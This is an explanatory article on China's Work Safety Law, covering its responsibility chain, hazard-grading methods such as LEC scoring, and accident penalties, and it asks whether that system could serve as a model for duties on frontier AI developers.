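# China's work-safety responsibility system as a template for the duties of frontier AI developers

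## What is China's work-safety responsibility system, and why compare AI rules with it?

China's work-safety responsibility system is the body of law and administrative practice that makes companies, and particular people inside them, responsible for accidents in the course of business. Its central statute is the Work Safety Law, which the national legislature passed in 2002 and has amended three times. Work safety (安全生产, *anquan shengchan*) means preventing deaths, injuries and losses during production and business. The law covers restaurants, warehouses and offices as well as coal mines and chemical plants. Workplace accidents still killed more than 18,000 people in 2025, according to the emergency ministry's figures in China Daily's *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (2026).

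Since 2022 China has also issued rules for algorithms and generative AI. Like the factory rules, parts of them expect a company to name a responsible person and assess its own systems. Other governments are arguing over whether to place new duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. The question is hard because a developer knows far more about its model than any official does, while the gravest harms under discussion, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, would fall on people with no connection to the company. Opponents of new duties reply that nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to legislate on them, and that whoever misuses a model is to blame.

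### How the law works

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021, official English text) applies the law to every entity engaged in production and business within China. Article 3 gives the company primary responsibility (主体责任) for safety and the government the job of regulating it. Under Article 5, the "principal person in charge", meaning whoever actually runs the company, is the first person responsible for its safety, and the other managers are responsible for safety in the areas they manage.

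Article 4 also requires a company to grade its risks and control them by grade, and to keep looking for hazards and correcting them. Chinese officials call this combination "dual prevention". Under Article 15, a company remains responsible for safety even when it pays a specialist firm for safety services.

Penalties rise with the harm. The law sorts accidents into four tiers, from general to extremely serious, by deaths, injuries and direct economic loss. A principal person in charge who neglected these duties before an accident is fined 40% of the previous year's income for an accident in the lowest tier and 100% for one in the highest. If the authorities catch the neglect before anyone gets hurt, the initial fine is 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. The system therefore relies on fear of accidents to make managers inspect their own operations honestly, which works best where accidents are frequent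 enough for managers to fear them.

### Four versions in two decades

China's legislature passed the first version of the Work Safety Law in 2002. *周德副局长解读新修订《安全生产法》的重点内容* (2021), a commentary by the emergency management bureau of Xuancheng, Anhui province (宣城市应急管理局), puts workplace deaths that year at about 140,000, the historical peak. The first amendment, in 2009, only corrected a reference to a public-order statute that had changed its name, as the insurer Sompo's *新安全生产法解读* explains.

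The 2014 amendment was more substantial. The government told legislators that companies were not carrying out their safety responsibilities and that illegal production kept recurring despite bans. The amendment required companies to set up a system for finding and fixing hazards, raised the maximum fine for an accident to 20 million yuan, and let regulators have the electricity cut off at sites that defied a stop order. It also created a public register of offenders, because officials had noticed that some firms, especially listed companies, worried more about public exposure than about fines.

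In 2021 the legislature amended the law again, with 42 changes touching about a third of the articles. Several trace back to particular kinds of accident. After a leaking Sinopec oil pipeline exploded at Huangdao in 2013, Xi Jinping visited the site and set out what officials call the "three musts", which require whoever manages an industry, a line of business or a production process to manage its safety too. Article 3 now contains this rule. According to the Xuancheng bureau, gas explosions in restaurants led to the duty to install gas alarms, and deaths among contract crews in mines led to a ban on lending out construction licences.

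The Ministry of Emergency Management sent its draft of the 2021 amendment to the State Council, China's cabinet, two years before the January 2021 explosion at a gold mine in Qixia, Shandong. The explosion therefore did not prompt the draft, although Xinhua's *China increases penalties for workplace safety violations in new law amendment* (2021) illustrated the law's adoption with a photograph of rescuers at the mine. The first reason given in the bill's official explanatory note, *关于《中华人民共和国安全生产法（修正草案）》的说明*, is that legislators had to turn into law the policy in a document that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued together in December 2016. The note also cites the government reorganisation of 2018, which moved work safety into the new ministry.

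### The legal ladder

A Chinese rule's rank determines how much force it can have. Laws rank highest, and only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass them. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues, rank next. One example is its 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating accidents. Individual ministries write measures, which rank lower. Standards fill in the technical detail. Many standards are voluntary, but Article 11 of the Work Safety Law requires companies to follow the national and industry standards for work safety.

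Party documents have no formal rank in the legal hierarchy, but they are often issued first, as the 2016 document was. Ministries cite them openly. A 2022 measure on how much companies must set aside for safety, *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法*, cites the Work Safety Law, the 2016 document and two State Council papers as its basis.

The ranking matters for AI because China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and generative AI services (2023) are ministry measures. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry with no higher statute to rely on can introduce only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council. It could copy every duty in the Work Safety Law and still be unable to fine a chief executive a year's income. A measure can carry heavier penalties only by referring to an existing law, as the generative AI measures do with the statutes on cybersecurity, data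 security and personal information.

### Two regulators and one word

The Ministry of Emergency Management oversees work safety nationally, its local counterparts do so in each province, city and county, and other ministries supervise their own industries. The State Council's Work Safety Committee, 国务院安全生产委员会 (2020), divided the work among thirty-seven bodies, including the sports and cultural relics administrations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of algorithms and generative AI, is not on the list. The closest areas it does cover are telecoms, assigned to the industry ministry, and internet cafés, which the culture ministry inspects. A closing clause covers any other department whose mandate includes safety duties, without naming any.

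The separation is incomplete. The CAC issued the generative AI measures jointly with six other bodies, including the industry, education and public security ministries, and all six appear on the work-safety list. Officials from ministries with years of work-safety duties therefore took part in drafting AI rules. They could have borrowed from the work-safety system, but this does not show that they did.

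The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also complicates the comparison because it means both "safety" and "security". In the Work Safety Law, it concerns people's lives and property. In the State Council's 2024 regulation on network data (网络数据安全管理条例), it concerns protecting data from tampering, leaks and theft, and Article 3 ties the subject to the Party's doctrine of national security. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both meanings. Its English title uses "safety", but its first version came from the national committee for cybersecurity standards (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). So when a Chinese AI rule gives a company "primary responsibility for *anquan*", the duty may be to keep forbidden content off a service, and a reader who knows the Work Safety Law could easily mistake that for a duty to prevent injuries.

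### Does the law already bind AI companies?

China's Work Safety Law applies to AI developers, though mostly as employers and operators of buildings. Article 2 covers entities that do business within China, which includes an AI laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou. Article 4 requires companies in the "platform economy or other emerging industries" to set up a safety responsibility system covering all staff, train their employees and meet the law's other obligations. Under Article 10, if no department is clearly responsible for supervising a new industry, the local government, at county level or above, picks one "based on the principle of similarity in business".

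Neither provision was in the original bill, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国安全生产法(修正草案)*, which the legislature published for comment in January 2021. The platform clause had appeared by the second reading on 7 June, three days before the final vote. Xinhua's *China to strengthen work-safety supervision for platform economy* (2021) defined the platform economy as activity that runs through digital platforms, "typically online matchmakers or technology frameworks". Legislators were most likely thinking of delivery and ride-hailing firms, whose workers get hurt on the road. But "other emerging industries" is open-ended, and it would be odd to read it as excluding AI.

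So the law places many duties on an AI company. If a fire breaks out in the battery room of its data centre, or a technician dies of an electric shock, investigators will ask what the principal person in charge did beforehand. A company with more than a hundred employees needs a safety department or full-time safety staff, whatever it makes. It is less certain which officials would inspect an AI company. One city might assign its AI firms to the local branch of the industry ministry, reasoning that AI resembles telecoms, and another might leave them with the emergency bureau.

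The law does not clearly cover harm from AI models. Its heaviest fines are for accidents, and its lighter ones are for neglecting the duties meant to prevent them. The State Council's 2007 regulation covers accidents that happen in the course of production or business and cause deaths, injuries or direct economic loss. People may die if a stranger uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, or if a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and sells them, but it is hard to describe either event as an accident in the developer's production. Harm that builds up slowly or happens abroad is no easier to fit under the regulation.

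A harder case is an AI system that controls a chemical plant and causes an explosion. That is plainly a work-safety accident, but it is the plant's accident, and the plant's manager is the first person responsible. Article 15 suggests that blaming a supplier would help little. The developer may be the only party able to find the fault, but it would be involved as a vendor.

There is a reasonable argument that the law could cover harm to a chatbot's users, because it already protects people other than workers. Restaurant gas alarms protect diners, and the insurance that eight high-risk industries must buy covers third parties too. But the outsiders these provisions protect are mostly physically near something dangerous, and the law's tools (alarms, exits, registers of hazardous materials) assume a site that an inspector can walk around. A regulator could stretch the text to cover a model's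 output, but would find few tools in it for regulating that output.

China has tended to deal with special dangers through special laws. Article 2 of the Work Safety Law defers to separate rules on fire, nuclear safety, road traffic and several other kinds of transport. In August 2026 legislators took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, so the AI systems most obviously able to kill someone are on course to be regulated under a separate law. Hazardous chemicals also have their own law, described in Xinhua's *China adopts hazardous chemicals safety law* (2025). It took effect in May 2026 and covers dangerous substances from production through storage and transport to emergency response. Work-safety law has no comparable rules covering an AI model from training to use.

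### Borrowing, shared ancestry or coincidence

Even if the Work Safety Law does not govern AI models, its logic may have influenced the rules that do. No Chinese official is known to have described the AI rules as a copy of work-safety law, so the reason for the resemblance is uncertain. The drafters may have borrowed directly from a scheme they knew from mines and factories. Or both sets of rules may draw on the same Party ideas about responsibility. The explanatory note to the 2021 amendment mentions balancing development with *anquan* (safety or security), and the network data regulation uses a close variant of the phrase, though each could have adopted it independently. The resemblance may also be a coincidence, since any regulator is likely to ask for a named responsible person and a self-assessment when companies understand their own dangers better than it does.

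Shared vocabulary cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. Borrowing becomes the more likely explanation if AI rules contain features peculiar to work safety, such as a written safety duty for every post, official accident tiers, or fines tied to a manager's own income. If the only shared features also appear in European or American AI laws, coincidence is enough to explain them, since the drafters of those laws had no reason to consult a Chinese statute on mines and factories.

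## Who answers for safety inside a Chinese company, and what must they check?

Safety duties inside the company begin with its head and extend down to a written duty for every post. These written duties are one of the possible signs of borrowing.

### The head of the company

Article 5 puts the principal person in charge first but does not define the term, though some local rules do. In Shanghai's work safety regulations (Shanghai Municipality, 2021), the term "chief leader" covers both the legal representative and the person who actually holds the highest management authority. This makes it harder for an owner to run a firm through a nominee named on the registration papers.

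Article 21 gives the head seven duties:

1. set up the all-staff responsibility system, see that people carry it out, and work towards official safety standards;
2. organise the writing and use of safety rules and operating procedures;
3. organise a training plan and carry it out;
4. make sure the company really spends what safety requires;
5. organise dual prevention, check on safety work and eliminate hazards promptly;
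6. organise an emergency plan for accidents;
7. report accidents promptly and truthfully.

Four of the head's seven duties begin with the verb "organise" (组织) in the Chinese text, so the head can leave the drafting to others but still answers for the result. All but the last are duties to build and run a system. The law does not require the head to guarantee that nobody gets hurt, and an accident alone does not trigger its income-based fines. Those apply when neglect of these duties leads to an accident, or when the head fails to organise a rescue, abandons the post or misreports the accident afterwards. On that wording, a head who can prove they carried out all seven duties, and who responds properly to the accident, has a defence even after a fatal explosion. This is fair to careful managers, but it also gives careless ones a reason to collect evidence of compliance.

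Under Article 23, the company's decision-making body, its principal person in charge or, in a business with a single owner, the investor must guarantee enough funding for safety and answer for the consequences of a shortage. A board that refuses to pay for ventilation therefore cannot easily put all the blame on the chief executive.

Beijing's municipal rules on companies' primary responsibility for work safety (北京市生产经营单位安全生产主体责任规定, amended in 2021) also require the head of a company to study safety at least once a quarter and report on it to the workers' assembly once a year.

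### A duty for every post

Under Article 22, a company's all-staff responsibility system must specify, for each post (各岗位), the responsible persons, the scope of their responsibilities and the standards for assessing them. A company that covers only its managers has therefore not complied. The National People's Congress's English translation omits "for each post".

The document must include people who would not think of safety as their job. A crane operator's entry might cover the daily check of the hook and cable, and a purchasing manager's the quality of the harnesses the company buys. Beijing requires companies to assess everyone against these entries each year and to base safety rewards and punishments on the results. Shanghai requires them to publish the system to all employees.

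Article 5 of China's Work Safety Law still places responsibility first on the company's head, and building the all-staff responsibility system is the first of the head's own seven duties. The law firm Zhong Lun therefore overstates the 2021 amendment when it describes it, in *Compliance with China's Amended Work Safety Law*, as replacing the responsibility of the principal person in charge with that of the entire personnel. But the firm's reading points to a real danger. Once every post has a written duty, a company can respond to an accident by blaming whoever failed to perform theirs, and Article 107 tells companies to discipline workers who break safety rules. How much blame stays at the top depends on whether investigators also ask who designed and funded the job.

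### People who can object

Every company needs somebody whose job includes safety. Under Article 24, mines, metal smelters, builders, transport firms and businesses that make, sell, store or load dangerous goods must have a safety department or full-time safety managers whatever their size. Other companies with more than 100 employees must do the same, and smaller ones may use part-time staff.

The law sets no ratio of safety managers to employees, and local ratios differ a lot. A company with 5,000 employees needs at least five full-time safety managers in Shanghai and 25 in Beijing, where the minimum is 0.5% of the workforce. These figures apply to businesses that neither city singles out as dangerous, which would include an AI laboratory.

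Safety managers draft rules, run training, organise the assessment of dangers and inspect the site. Article 25 also requires them to stop orders that break the rules, even orders from a superior. Article 26 requires the company to hear their opinion before it makes a business decision that affects safety. Beijing's examples include the safety budget, new processes and plans to contract work out. The company only has to listen, and can still go ahead if they object.

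Article 27 requires company heads and safety managers in the dangerous industries to pass a free examination set by the regulator. Shanghai requires them to retrain and pass it again after an employee dies in an accident. Mines, smelters and firms that make, store or load dangerous goods must also employ certified safety engineers.

Article 26 forbids companies from cutting safety managers' pay or dismissing them for doing their job. Mines, smelters and firms that make or store dangerous goods must also notify the regulator when they appoint or remove a safety manager, so an official will at least hear of it if a company removes one for raising problems.

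If safety managers find a problem they cannot fix, Article 46 requires them to report it to the responsible leader, who must deal with it promptly. If the problem is a major hazard and the leader does not act, the managers may report it to the regulator, which must then handle it. The Chinese verb is "may" (可以), so a manager who does not report the hazard to the regulator does not break this article. Under Article 74, anyone else can also report a hazard, without telling the leader first.

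Ordinary workers have two further rights. Article 54 lets them refuse orders that break the rules or force them into dangerous work. Article 55 lets them stop work in an emergency that directly threatens their lives, or leave after taking whatever emergency measures they can. The company may not cut their pay or end their contracts for using either right.

These protections are weaker than they look because the law's chapter on legal liability sets no specific penalty for companies that retaliate, though it does penalize companies that make workers sign away the company's liability for accidents. A worker who loses a job after refusing an order would have to rely on employment law and would probably have to argue about the real reason for the dismissal.

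### Dual prevention, step by step

Article 41 contains both halves of dual prevention. The first covers risks (风险), meaning what could go wrong in a place or job even when everyone follows the rules. The second covers hazards (隐患), meaning faults that already exist, such as a disconnected gas alarm or a locked fire exit. English translations often use "hazard" for both, and also for a "danger source" (危险源), the thing or activity that could do the damage, so the system looks more repetitive than it is.

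The law leaves the method to ministries and local governments. Shenzhen's market regulator (2024) has issued general rules for all companies, while other guides cover a single industry. The Ministry of Water Resources details the procedure for water projects in a draft standard, *水利水电工程危险源辨识与风险评价导则*. The draft was awaiting approval in April 2026 and builds on trial guidelines that the ministry issued between 2018 and 2023. Suppose a contractor is using it on a reservoir site, where a crew is digging at the foot of an earth slope 20 metres high.

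The company first lists its danger sources, including those in work it has contracted out. For each one it records the location, what could trigger an accident and what kind of accident could follow. For an excavation, the trigger could be bad ground or careless digging, and the accident could be a collapse. Under Shaanxi's guide for hazardous-chemical companies, firms break each job into steps and look for the danger in every step.

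The company then grades each risk by how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The ministry and Shanghai both use four grades. On water projects, red stands for major risks, orange for relatively large ones, yellow for general ones and blue for low ones, and the company marks these colours on a map of the site.

Next, the company chooses controls to match the grade and names a person responsible for each danger source. For the slope, the controls might be a gentler angle, timber props and a ban on heavy vehicles near the edge. In a guide for metal smelters, Yunnan's work-safety bureau (2017) has companies grade each risk and decide at the same time which level of management controls it. Shanghai requires warning signs wherever there is a risk in the top two grades.

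The company then looks for hazards. An inspector from the safety department might find that the crew has removed a prop, or that water is seeping out of the slope. The company must correct the fault promptly, truthfully record the fault and the correction, and tell employees through their assembly or a noticeboard. When it cannot fix a fault quickly, Shanghai requires interim controls and a written plan with measures, a named person, a deadline, a budget and emergency arrangements.

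If the hazard is major, the Chinese text also requires the company to report it to both the regulator and the workers' assembly, though the English translation appears to let the company choose between them. The local regulator must then enter the hazard in an information system and press the company until the hazard is gone. Under Article 118, ministries, not companies, set the criteria for what counts as major.

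The company has to repeat the assessment when conditions change. On water projects, such changes include new equipment, an accident on the site, and an accident from a similar danger source at another company within the past month. The last of these lets companies learn from others' accidents with little effort, if they hear about them.

### Scoring one risk

For risks that could injure people directly, many Chinese companies use a score called LEC, which stands for likelihood, exposure and consequence:

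D = L × E × C

The method comes from the United States. Graham and Kinney (1980) described it in *Practical Safety Analysis System for Hazards Control*, with examples from the explosives industry, where both had worked on safety.

On the water ministry's scale, likelihood (L) runs from 0.2 for a practically impossible accident to 10 for one that should be fully expected. Exposure (E) runs from 0.5 for very rare to 10 for continuous. Consequence (C) runs from 3 for an accident that causes serious injury but no deaths to 100 for one that kills 30 people or more.

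Suppose a slope collapse is possible but not frequent, which gives an L of 3. The crew works below the slope every day, so E is 6. A collapse would bury between three and nine people, so C is 15. The score is 3 × 6 × 15 = 270. Scores up to 70 count as low risk, up to 160 as general, up to 320 as relatively large, and anything higher as major. The excavation is therefore a relatively large risk, which is coded orange.

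Every number in that calculation is a judgement. If the site manager believes a collapse would be a complete surprise, L drops from 3 to 1, the score drops to 90, and the slope's rating changes to yellow. Under the ministry's reference table, this type of excavation can score anywhere from 18 to 900, which spans all four grades. *Improved LEC Model of the Same Type Accidents for High-Danger Industries*, a conference paper, describes the method as widely used but too subjective to apply directly.

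The ministry limits this freedom in two ways. It classes some dangers as major risks without scoring them, such as digging at an earth slope 30 metres or higher. It also requires companies to manage low risks as if they were general ones, so a company gains little by rating a general (yellow) risk as low (blue).

The score also depends on who assigns it. On construction sites, participants either average their values for L or agree on one. At dams and pumping stations already in operation, the draft recommends a weighted average: 0.3 for the organisation's leaders, 0.5 for department heads and 0.2 for operating staff. If the operators put L at 6 and both layers of management put it at 1, the result is 2. The draft gives the least weight to the staff closest to the machinery because, the ministry reasons, managers can see the condition of the whole project.

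The scales themselves also differ. 别念 and colleagues, in a paper on confined-space work in the power industry, give a C of 15 to an accident that kills one or two people. Graham and Kinney also use 15 for a single death. The water ministry uses 7, because its rows for fatal accidents follow China's four official accident tiers. With L at 3 and E at 6, the same danger gets quite different grades:

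| Scale | Accident that kills one person | Accident that kills five people |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and Kinney | 270, high risk | 720, very high risk |
| 别念 and colleagues | 270, highly dangerous | 720, extremely dangerous |
| Water ministry draft | 126, general risk | 270, relatively large risk |

A score of 270 means little without knowing which table it came from. On the ministry's scale, a job with a real chance of killing one worker can be rated yellow, the same as many routine risks. On Graham and Kinney's scale, the same job would need immediate correction.

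Their original method also compared possible repairs. For a sticking press that loaded explosives, which had a risk score of 180, they multiplied the score by the share of risk each repair would remove and divided by a factor that rose with the repair's cost. Regrinding the shaft came to 52, a new press to 32, and frequent oiling to 13, which they considered of doubtful merit. The water ministry's draft adopts the score but not this comparison, so it helps a company judge how serious a hazard is but not choose which repair to make.

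LEC also works poorly when the potential victims are far from the hazard. It measures exposure as the time people spend near the danger, which suits a crew under a slope but not a village below a dam. The ministry's explanatory note acknowledges that nobody can set a value for exposure in the village's case. For failures that could bring down a structure, the draft therefore drops exposure and multiplies likelihood by severity, which is usually based on the structure's official rank.

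### Mines and dangerous goods

Article 20 forbids companies to operate without the safety conditions that laws and standards require. Most companies judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, but in a few industries officials check before work starts.

The stricter rules cover construction projects for mines, metal smelting, and the production, storage or loading of dangerous goods. Article 32 requires a safety assessment of each project. Under Article 33, the owner must submit the design of the safety facilities to the government for review, and the reviewing officials are responsible for the result. Under Article 34, the builder must follow the approved design, and the facilities must pass an acceptance check before production starts.

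The English translation gets this last step wrong by using "construction entities" for two different parties. In the Chinese text, the builder (施工单位) answers for the quality of the work, and the project's owner (建设单位) organises the acceptance check. If the English were right, builders would approve their own work. Even so, an owner eager to start production is hardly neutral, and Article 34 requires regulators to supervise the checks and verify the results. The government's firmest control is therefore at the design stage, when changes are still cheap.

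Some businesses also need permission to operate. In Shanghai, mines, construction firms and makers of dangerous chemicals or civil explosives must obtain a work-safety certificate before they start production. Article 39 requires approval under the relevant laws for making, selling, transporting, storing, using or disposing of dangerous goods.

Article 40 also requires companies to register major danger sources, which Article 117 defines as sites or facilities that hold dangerous goods at or above a threshold amount. For chemicals, a national standard sets the thresholds. The company must keep a file on each source, test and monitor it, write an emergency plan, and tell employees and others who might be affected what to do in an emergency. It must also report the details to the local emergency management department, but it does not have to wait for approval. Water officials use the same Chinese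 term more broadly, for anything that could cause an accident in the second tier or above.

Measuring quantity has an advantage over scoring risk, because an inspector can check how much a tank holds and a manager cannot argue that figure down the way he might argue a score down from 3 to 1. This method works only when people already know which substances are dangerous and roughly how much is too much. Under the Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law, the emergency ministry and ten other bodies keep the catalogue of hazardous chemicals. An AI laboratory is not in any of these industries, though its data centre could fall under the registration rule if it stored enough fuel.

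Companies remain responsible for safety even when the state must approve their work in advance. The hazardous chemicals law repeats that companies have primary responsibility, although officials check this industry most closely. The Shanghai emergency bureau's work plan for the year, *2026年上海市危险化学品安全监管工作要点* (上海市应急管理局, 2026), directs officials to verify permits and project reviews on site and bars new chemical production plants outside designated industrial parks. It also directs districts to make sure the people named as responsible for each major danger source do their jobs.

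### When inspection becomes paperwork

Outside the stricter industries, the system depends almost entirely on companies inspecting themselves honestly, and they have reasons not to. Complete records help the head of the company after an accident, even if nobody carried out the inspections. If the company honestly reports a major hazard, the regulator may also close the site until it is fixed. A company that cannot afford the repair, or does not want to pay for it, can avoid closure by rating the hazard as less severe or less likely to cause an accident.

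A risk score can mislead even when a company assigns it honestly. In *基于改进型LEC法的线路工程安全风险评估研究*, 刘 (2024) added accident statistics to the LEC formula for power-line projects, and dangers that had already caused accidents moved up in grade. This result follows partly from adding the statistics, but it also shows that the ordinary formula uses a company's estimate of likelihood without checking it against past accidents.

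In the December 2016 document behind the 2021 amendment, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council acknowledged that companies' poor performance of their primary responsibility was a prominent weakness, a problem broader than bad paperwork. The amendment has since written dual prevention into law, but Shanghai's 2026 plan still directs inspectors to violations that they find again and again (屡查屡犯).

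Article 62 of the Work Safety Law requires local governments to organise strict inspections of companies prone to major accidents, and emergency departments must work through an annual inspection plan. Under Article 65, inspectors may enter a site, read its records and question staff. They can order the company to remove a hazard at once and can seize substandard equipment. If the site is not safe while a major hazard remains, they must order people out of the danger area and can halt production. Production may then resume only after they have examined the site again.

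Article 70 lets the regulator cut off electricity at sites that defy a stop order. It may do so only if there is a real danger of an accident and the head of the department approves, and it must give the company 24 hours' notice except in an emergency. This works well for factories because cutting the power stops the machines even if the manager objects.

Inspectors cannot visit every company, so Beijing gives priority to those that have had an accident in the past three years, a safety penalty in the past two, or a confirmed complaint in the past year. All three criteria depend on past events. A dangerous company can meet none of them if it has been lucky, keeps its files in order and has workers who are afraid to complain. Inspectors also work for local governments, some of which, according to Zhong Lun, used to tolerate or ignore accidents. In response, the 2021 amendment allowed prosecutors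 to sue over serious violations, and they can sue regulators as well as companies.

Shanghai goes further with its most dangerous industries, requiring chemical producers, mines, smelters, builders and transport firms to send the regulator live data from sensors on important equipment, along with video monitoring data. Article 36 of the national law forbids companies from switching off safety monitors or falsifying their data. With a live feed, an official can compare a gas reading with the company's log for that day, but has no such check on an estimate that a collapse is "possible, but not frequent".

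## What penalties follow when an accident happens?

The penalty depends mainly on the damage an accident causes. The State Council set the thresholds for the four accident tiers in its 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating accidents. The fines below come from Articles 95 and 114 of the Work Safety Law.

| Tier | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on its head (share of last year's income) |
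|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | under 3 | under 10 | under 10 million | 300,000 to 1 million | 40% |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 to 50 million | 1 to 2 million | 60% |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 to 100 million | 2 to 10 million | 80% |
| Extremely serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | 10 to 20 million | 100% |

An accident enters a tier if it reaches any one of the three thresholds. A warehouse fire that hurts nobody but destroys 100 million yuan of property is in the same tier as an explosion that kills 30 people. The tier can also rise after the accident, because the company must report any further deaths that occur within 30 days (seven for fires and road accidents).

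Older summaries give lower penalties. CMS's *China* (2015), a law firm's note, describes the 2014 version of the law, which fined individuals 30% to 80% of their income and companies up to 20 million yuan. The 2021 amendment raised the percentage in every tier and let officials multiply a company's fine by two to five in especially grave cases, so the maximum is now 100 million yuan. Hou (2021) reported in *Amendment law to ensure workplace safety* that a vice-minister of emergency management gave the same figure the day after the vote.

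The emergency ministry's 2024 rules on accident fines list the conduct that triggers the multiplier, including switching off alarms, defying an order to stop work, running a mine or chemical business without a permit, obstructing inspectors, and continuing work despite a known major hazard. A company's conduct can therefore raise its fine more than the number of deaths does. If two people die after a firm has disabled its gas alarm, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, whereas a firm with none of this conduct pays at most 4 million for an accident that kills 12, unless injuries or losses push it into a higher band.

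### The investigation

The head of the company has one hour to report an accident to the authorities, and each level of government then has two hours to report it to the level above. County governments investigate general accidents, city governments relatively serious ones and provincial governments serious ones. The State Council, or a department it authorises, investigates extremely serious ones.

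The investigating team includes safety regulators, police, supervision officials and the trade union, and it must invite prosecutors to send someone. It has 60 days to report, not counting time spent on technical tests, and the government in charge can extend the deadline by another 60 days. In its report, the team must explain the cause, decide who was responsible and recommend punishments. Once the government approves the report, the relevant departments must impose penalties in line with that approval. Companies and managers can ask for a hearing before officials fine them, and can go to court afterwards.

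Article 87 of the Work Safety Law also requires investigators to examine the officials who approved or supervised the company. In a general accident, those officials may well work for the county that is running the investigation. The regulation allows but does not require a higher level of government to take over if it thinks this necessary. Article 86 requires the government, within a year of approving the report, to assess whether the company and officials have made the recommended changes and to publish the result.

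### An explosion that kills twelve

Suppose a factory explosion kills 12 people, injures few others and causes modest damage. Investigators find that the head of the company, who earned 1.5 million yuan last year, never organised the hazard inspections the law requires. The 12 deaths make this a serious accident.

The law allows a company fine of 2 to 10 million yuan in this tier, and the ministry's rules divide that range further. The fine is 2 to 4 million for 10 to 12 deaths, 4 to 6 million for 13 or 14, and 6 to 10 million for 15 to 29. The factory pays between 2 and 4 million. If it had also switched off its gas alarm, the multiplier would raise the range to between 4 and 20 million.

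The company's head pays 80% of last year's income, or 1.2 million yuan, and loses the job. Under Article 94, someone removed this way may not run any company for five years, and a person responsible for a serious or extremely serious accident may never run one in the same industry. Deputies and safety managers who neglected their duties pay 40% to 50% of their income in this tier, and officials suspend or revoke their safety qualifications.

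Article 110 imposes a further fine of 60% to 100% of a year's income on a head who conceals an accident, fails to organise a rescue at once or abandons the post during the investigation. A head who goes into hiding can also be detained for up to 15 days. Under the ministry's rules, fines of 80% or more apply only when the misconduct delayed the rescue, made the accident worse, hampered the investigation or had a major social impact. Officials add this fine to the first one, so the head in the example could owe up to 2.7 million yuan in total, or 180% of a year's income. Concealment would cost the company another 2 to 2.5 million yuan, or up to 4.5 million if it had any of those effects.

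The ministry's rules define income as the total that finance and tax authorities have verified. If false paperwork makes this impossible to establish, officials assume that the head earned five to ten times the average urban wage in the province, so a head can't escape the fine by falsifying a payslip. The rule is less effective against an owner who takes a modest salary and keeps most of their wealth in the company's shares, because the fine depends on income.

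### Neglect that hurts nobody

If an inspector had found the same neglect a week before the explosion, the head would have faced a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. The ministry's 2024 penalty scale sets it at 20,000 to 30,000 for one unmet duty, 30,000 to 40,000 for two and 40,000 to 50,000 for three or more. Hou explains that before 2021, officials could impose a fine of this size only if the offender missed a deadline to fix the problem. Now they can impose it as soon as they find the violation. A head who still does nothing pays up to 100,000 yuan, and the company must stop work until it corrects the problem.

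For a single unmet duty, the accident fine of 1.2 million yuan is 40 to 60 times the inspection fine. Whether it also gives the head a stronger reason to act depends on how likely each one is. If *q* is the yearly chance that an inspector catches the neglect and *p* the yearly chance that it causes this accident, the two expected fines are:

inspection: *q* × 30,000 yuan  
accident: *p* × 1,200,000 yuan

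The two fines cost the same on average when *p* is one-fortieth of *q*. If inspectors would catch the neglect one year in ten, the accident fine matters more only when the neglect would cause such an explosion more than once in 400 years. Many badly run fireworks workshops must exceed that rate. But for a plant where the yearly chance is one in 10,000, the accident fine costs the head an average of 120 yuan a year and the inspection fine 3,000, and neither amount would buy much ventilation.

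Prison and the loss of a career are worse than any fine, but they add little deterrence against rare disasters. By the same arithmetic, a head who would pay 30 million yuan to avoid those punishments should spend only 3,000 yuan a year to remove a one-in-10,000 annual risk. The deterrent may work better than this for two reasons. People may fear a punishment they have seen on the news more than its probability warrants. A salaried head also pays the fine personally while the company pays for the ventilation, so even a small fear can justify a large expense. The second reason does not apply to an owner-manager, who pays for both.

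Article 112 gives regulators a stronger penalty to use before an accident. If a company is fined and ordered to correct a violation but refuses, regulators may choose to repeat the fine every day, starting the day after the order. A company that is fined 50,000 yuan over a hazard and refuses to fix it for 30 days could owe another 1.5 million yuan.

Article 113 goes further and tells regulators to ask the local government to close a company in any of four situations:

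- it has a major hazard, and officials have penalised it three times within 180 days or four times within a year;
- it still fails to meet the legal safety conditions after a suspension;
- its failure to meet them has led to a serious or extremely serious accident;
- it refuses to obey an order to suspend production.

The head of a company that has been shut down may not run another for five years or, in serious cases, may never again run one in the same industry.

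A fireworks factory in Linli, Hunan, shows how a dangerous company can stay open despite these rules. It exploded in June 2025, killing nine people and injuring 26. Xinhua's reporters found in the county's inspection records that officials had opened cases against it for major hazards in 2023, 2024 and 2025, over changes to the use of workshops and the storage of too much explosive. In January 2025, town officials had stopped production for one day because four people were working in a room limited to two. The factory had renewed its safety permit in 2024, and the permit ran until September 2027. One case a year is well short of the four penalties in a year that trigger the repeat-offender rule, so the rule would probably not have closed the factory even if officials had applied it strictly. The local regulator told the reporters that his office had considered the firm worrying and watched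 it closely.

### Prison, with or without an accident

Emergency management officials impose the fines, but only courts can send people to prison. The *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) places safety offences in its chapter on endangering public security, which also covers arson and causing explosions.

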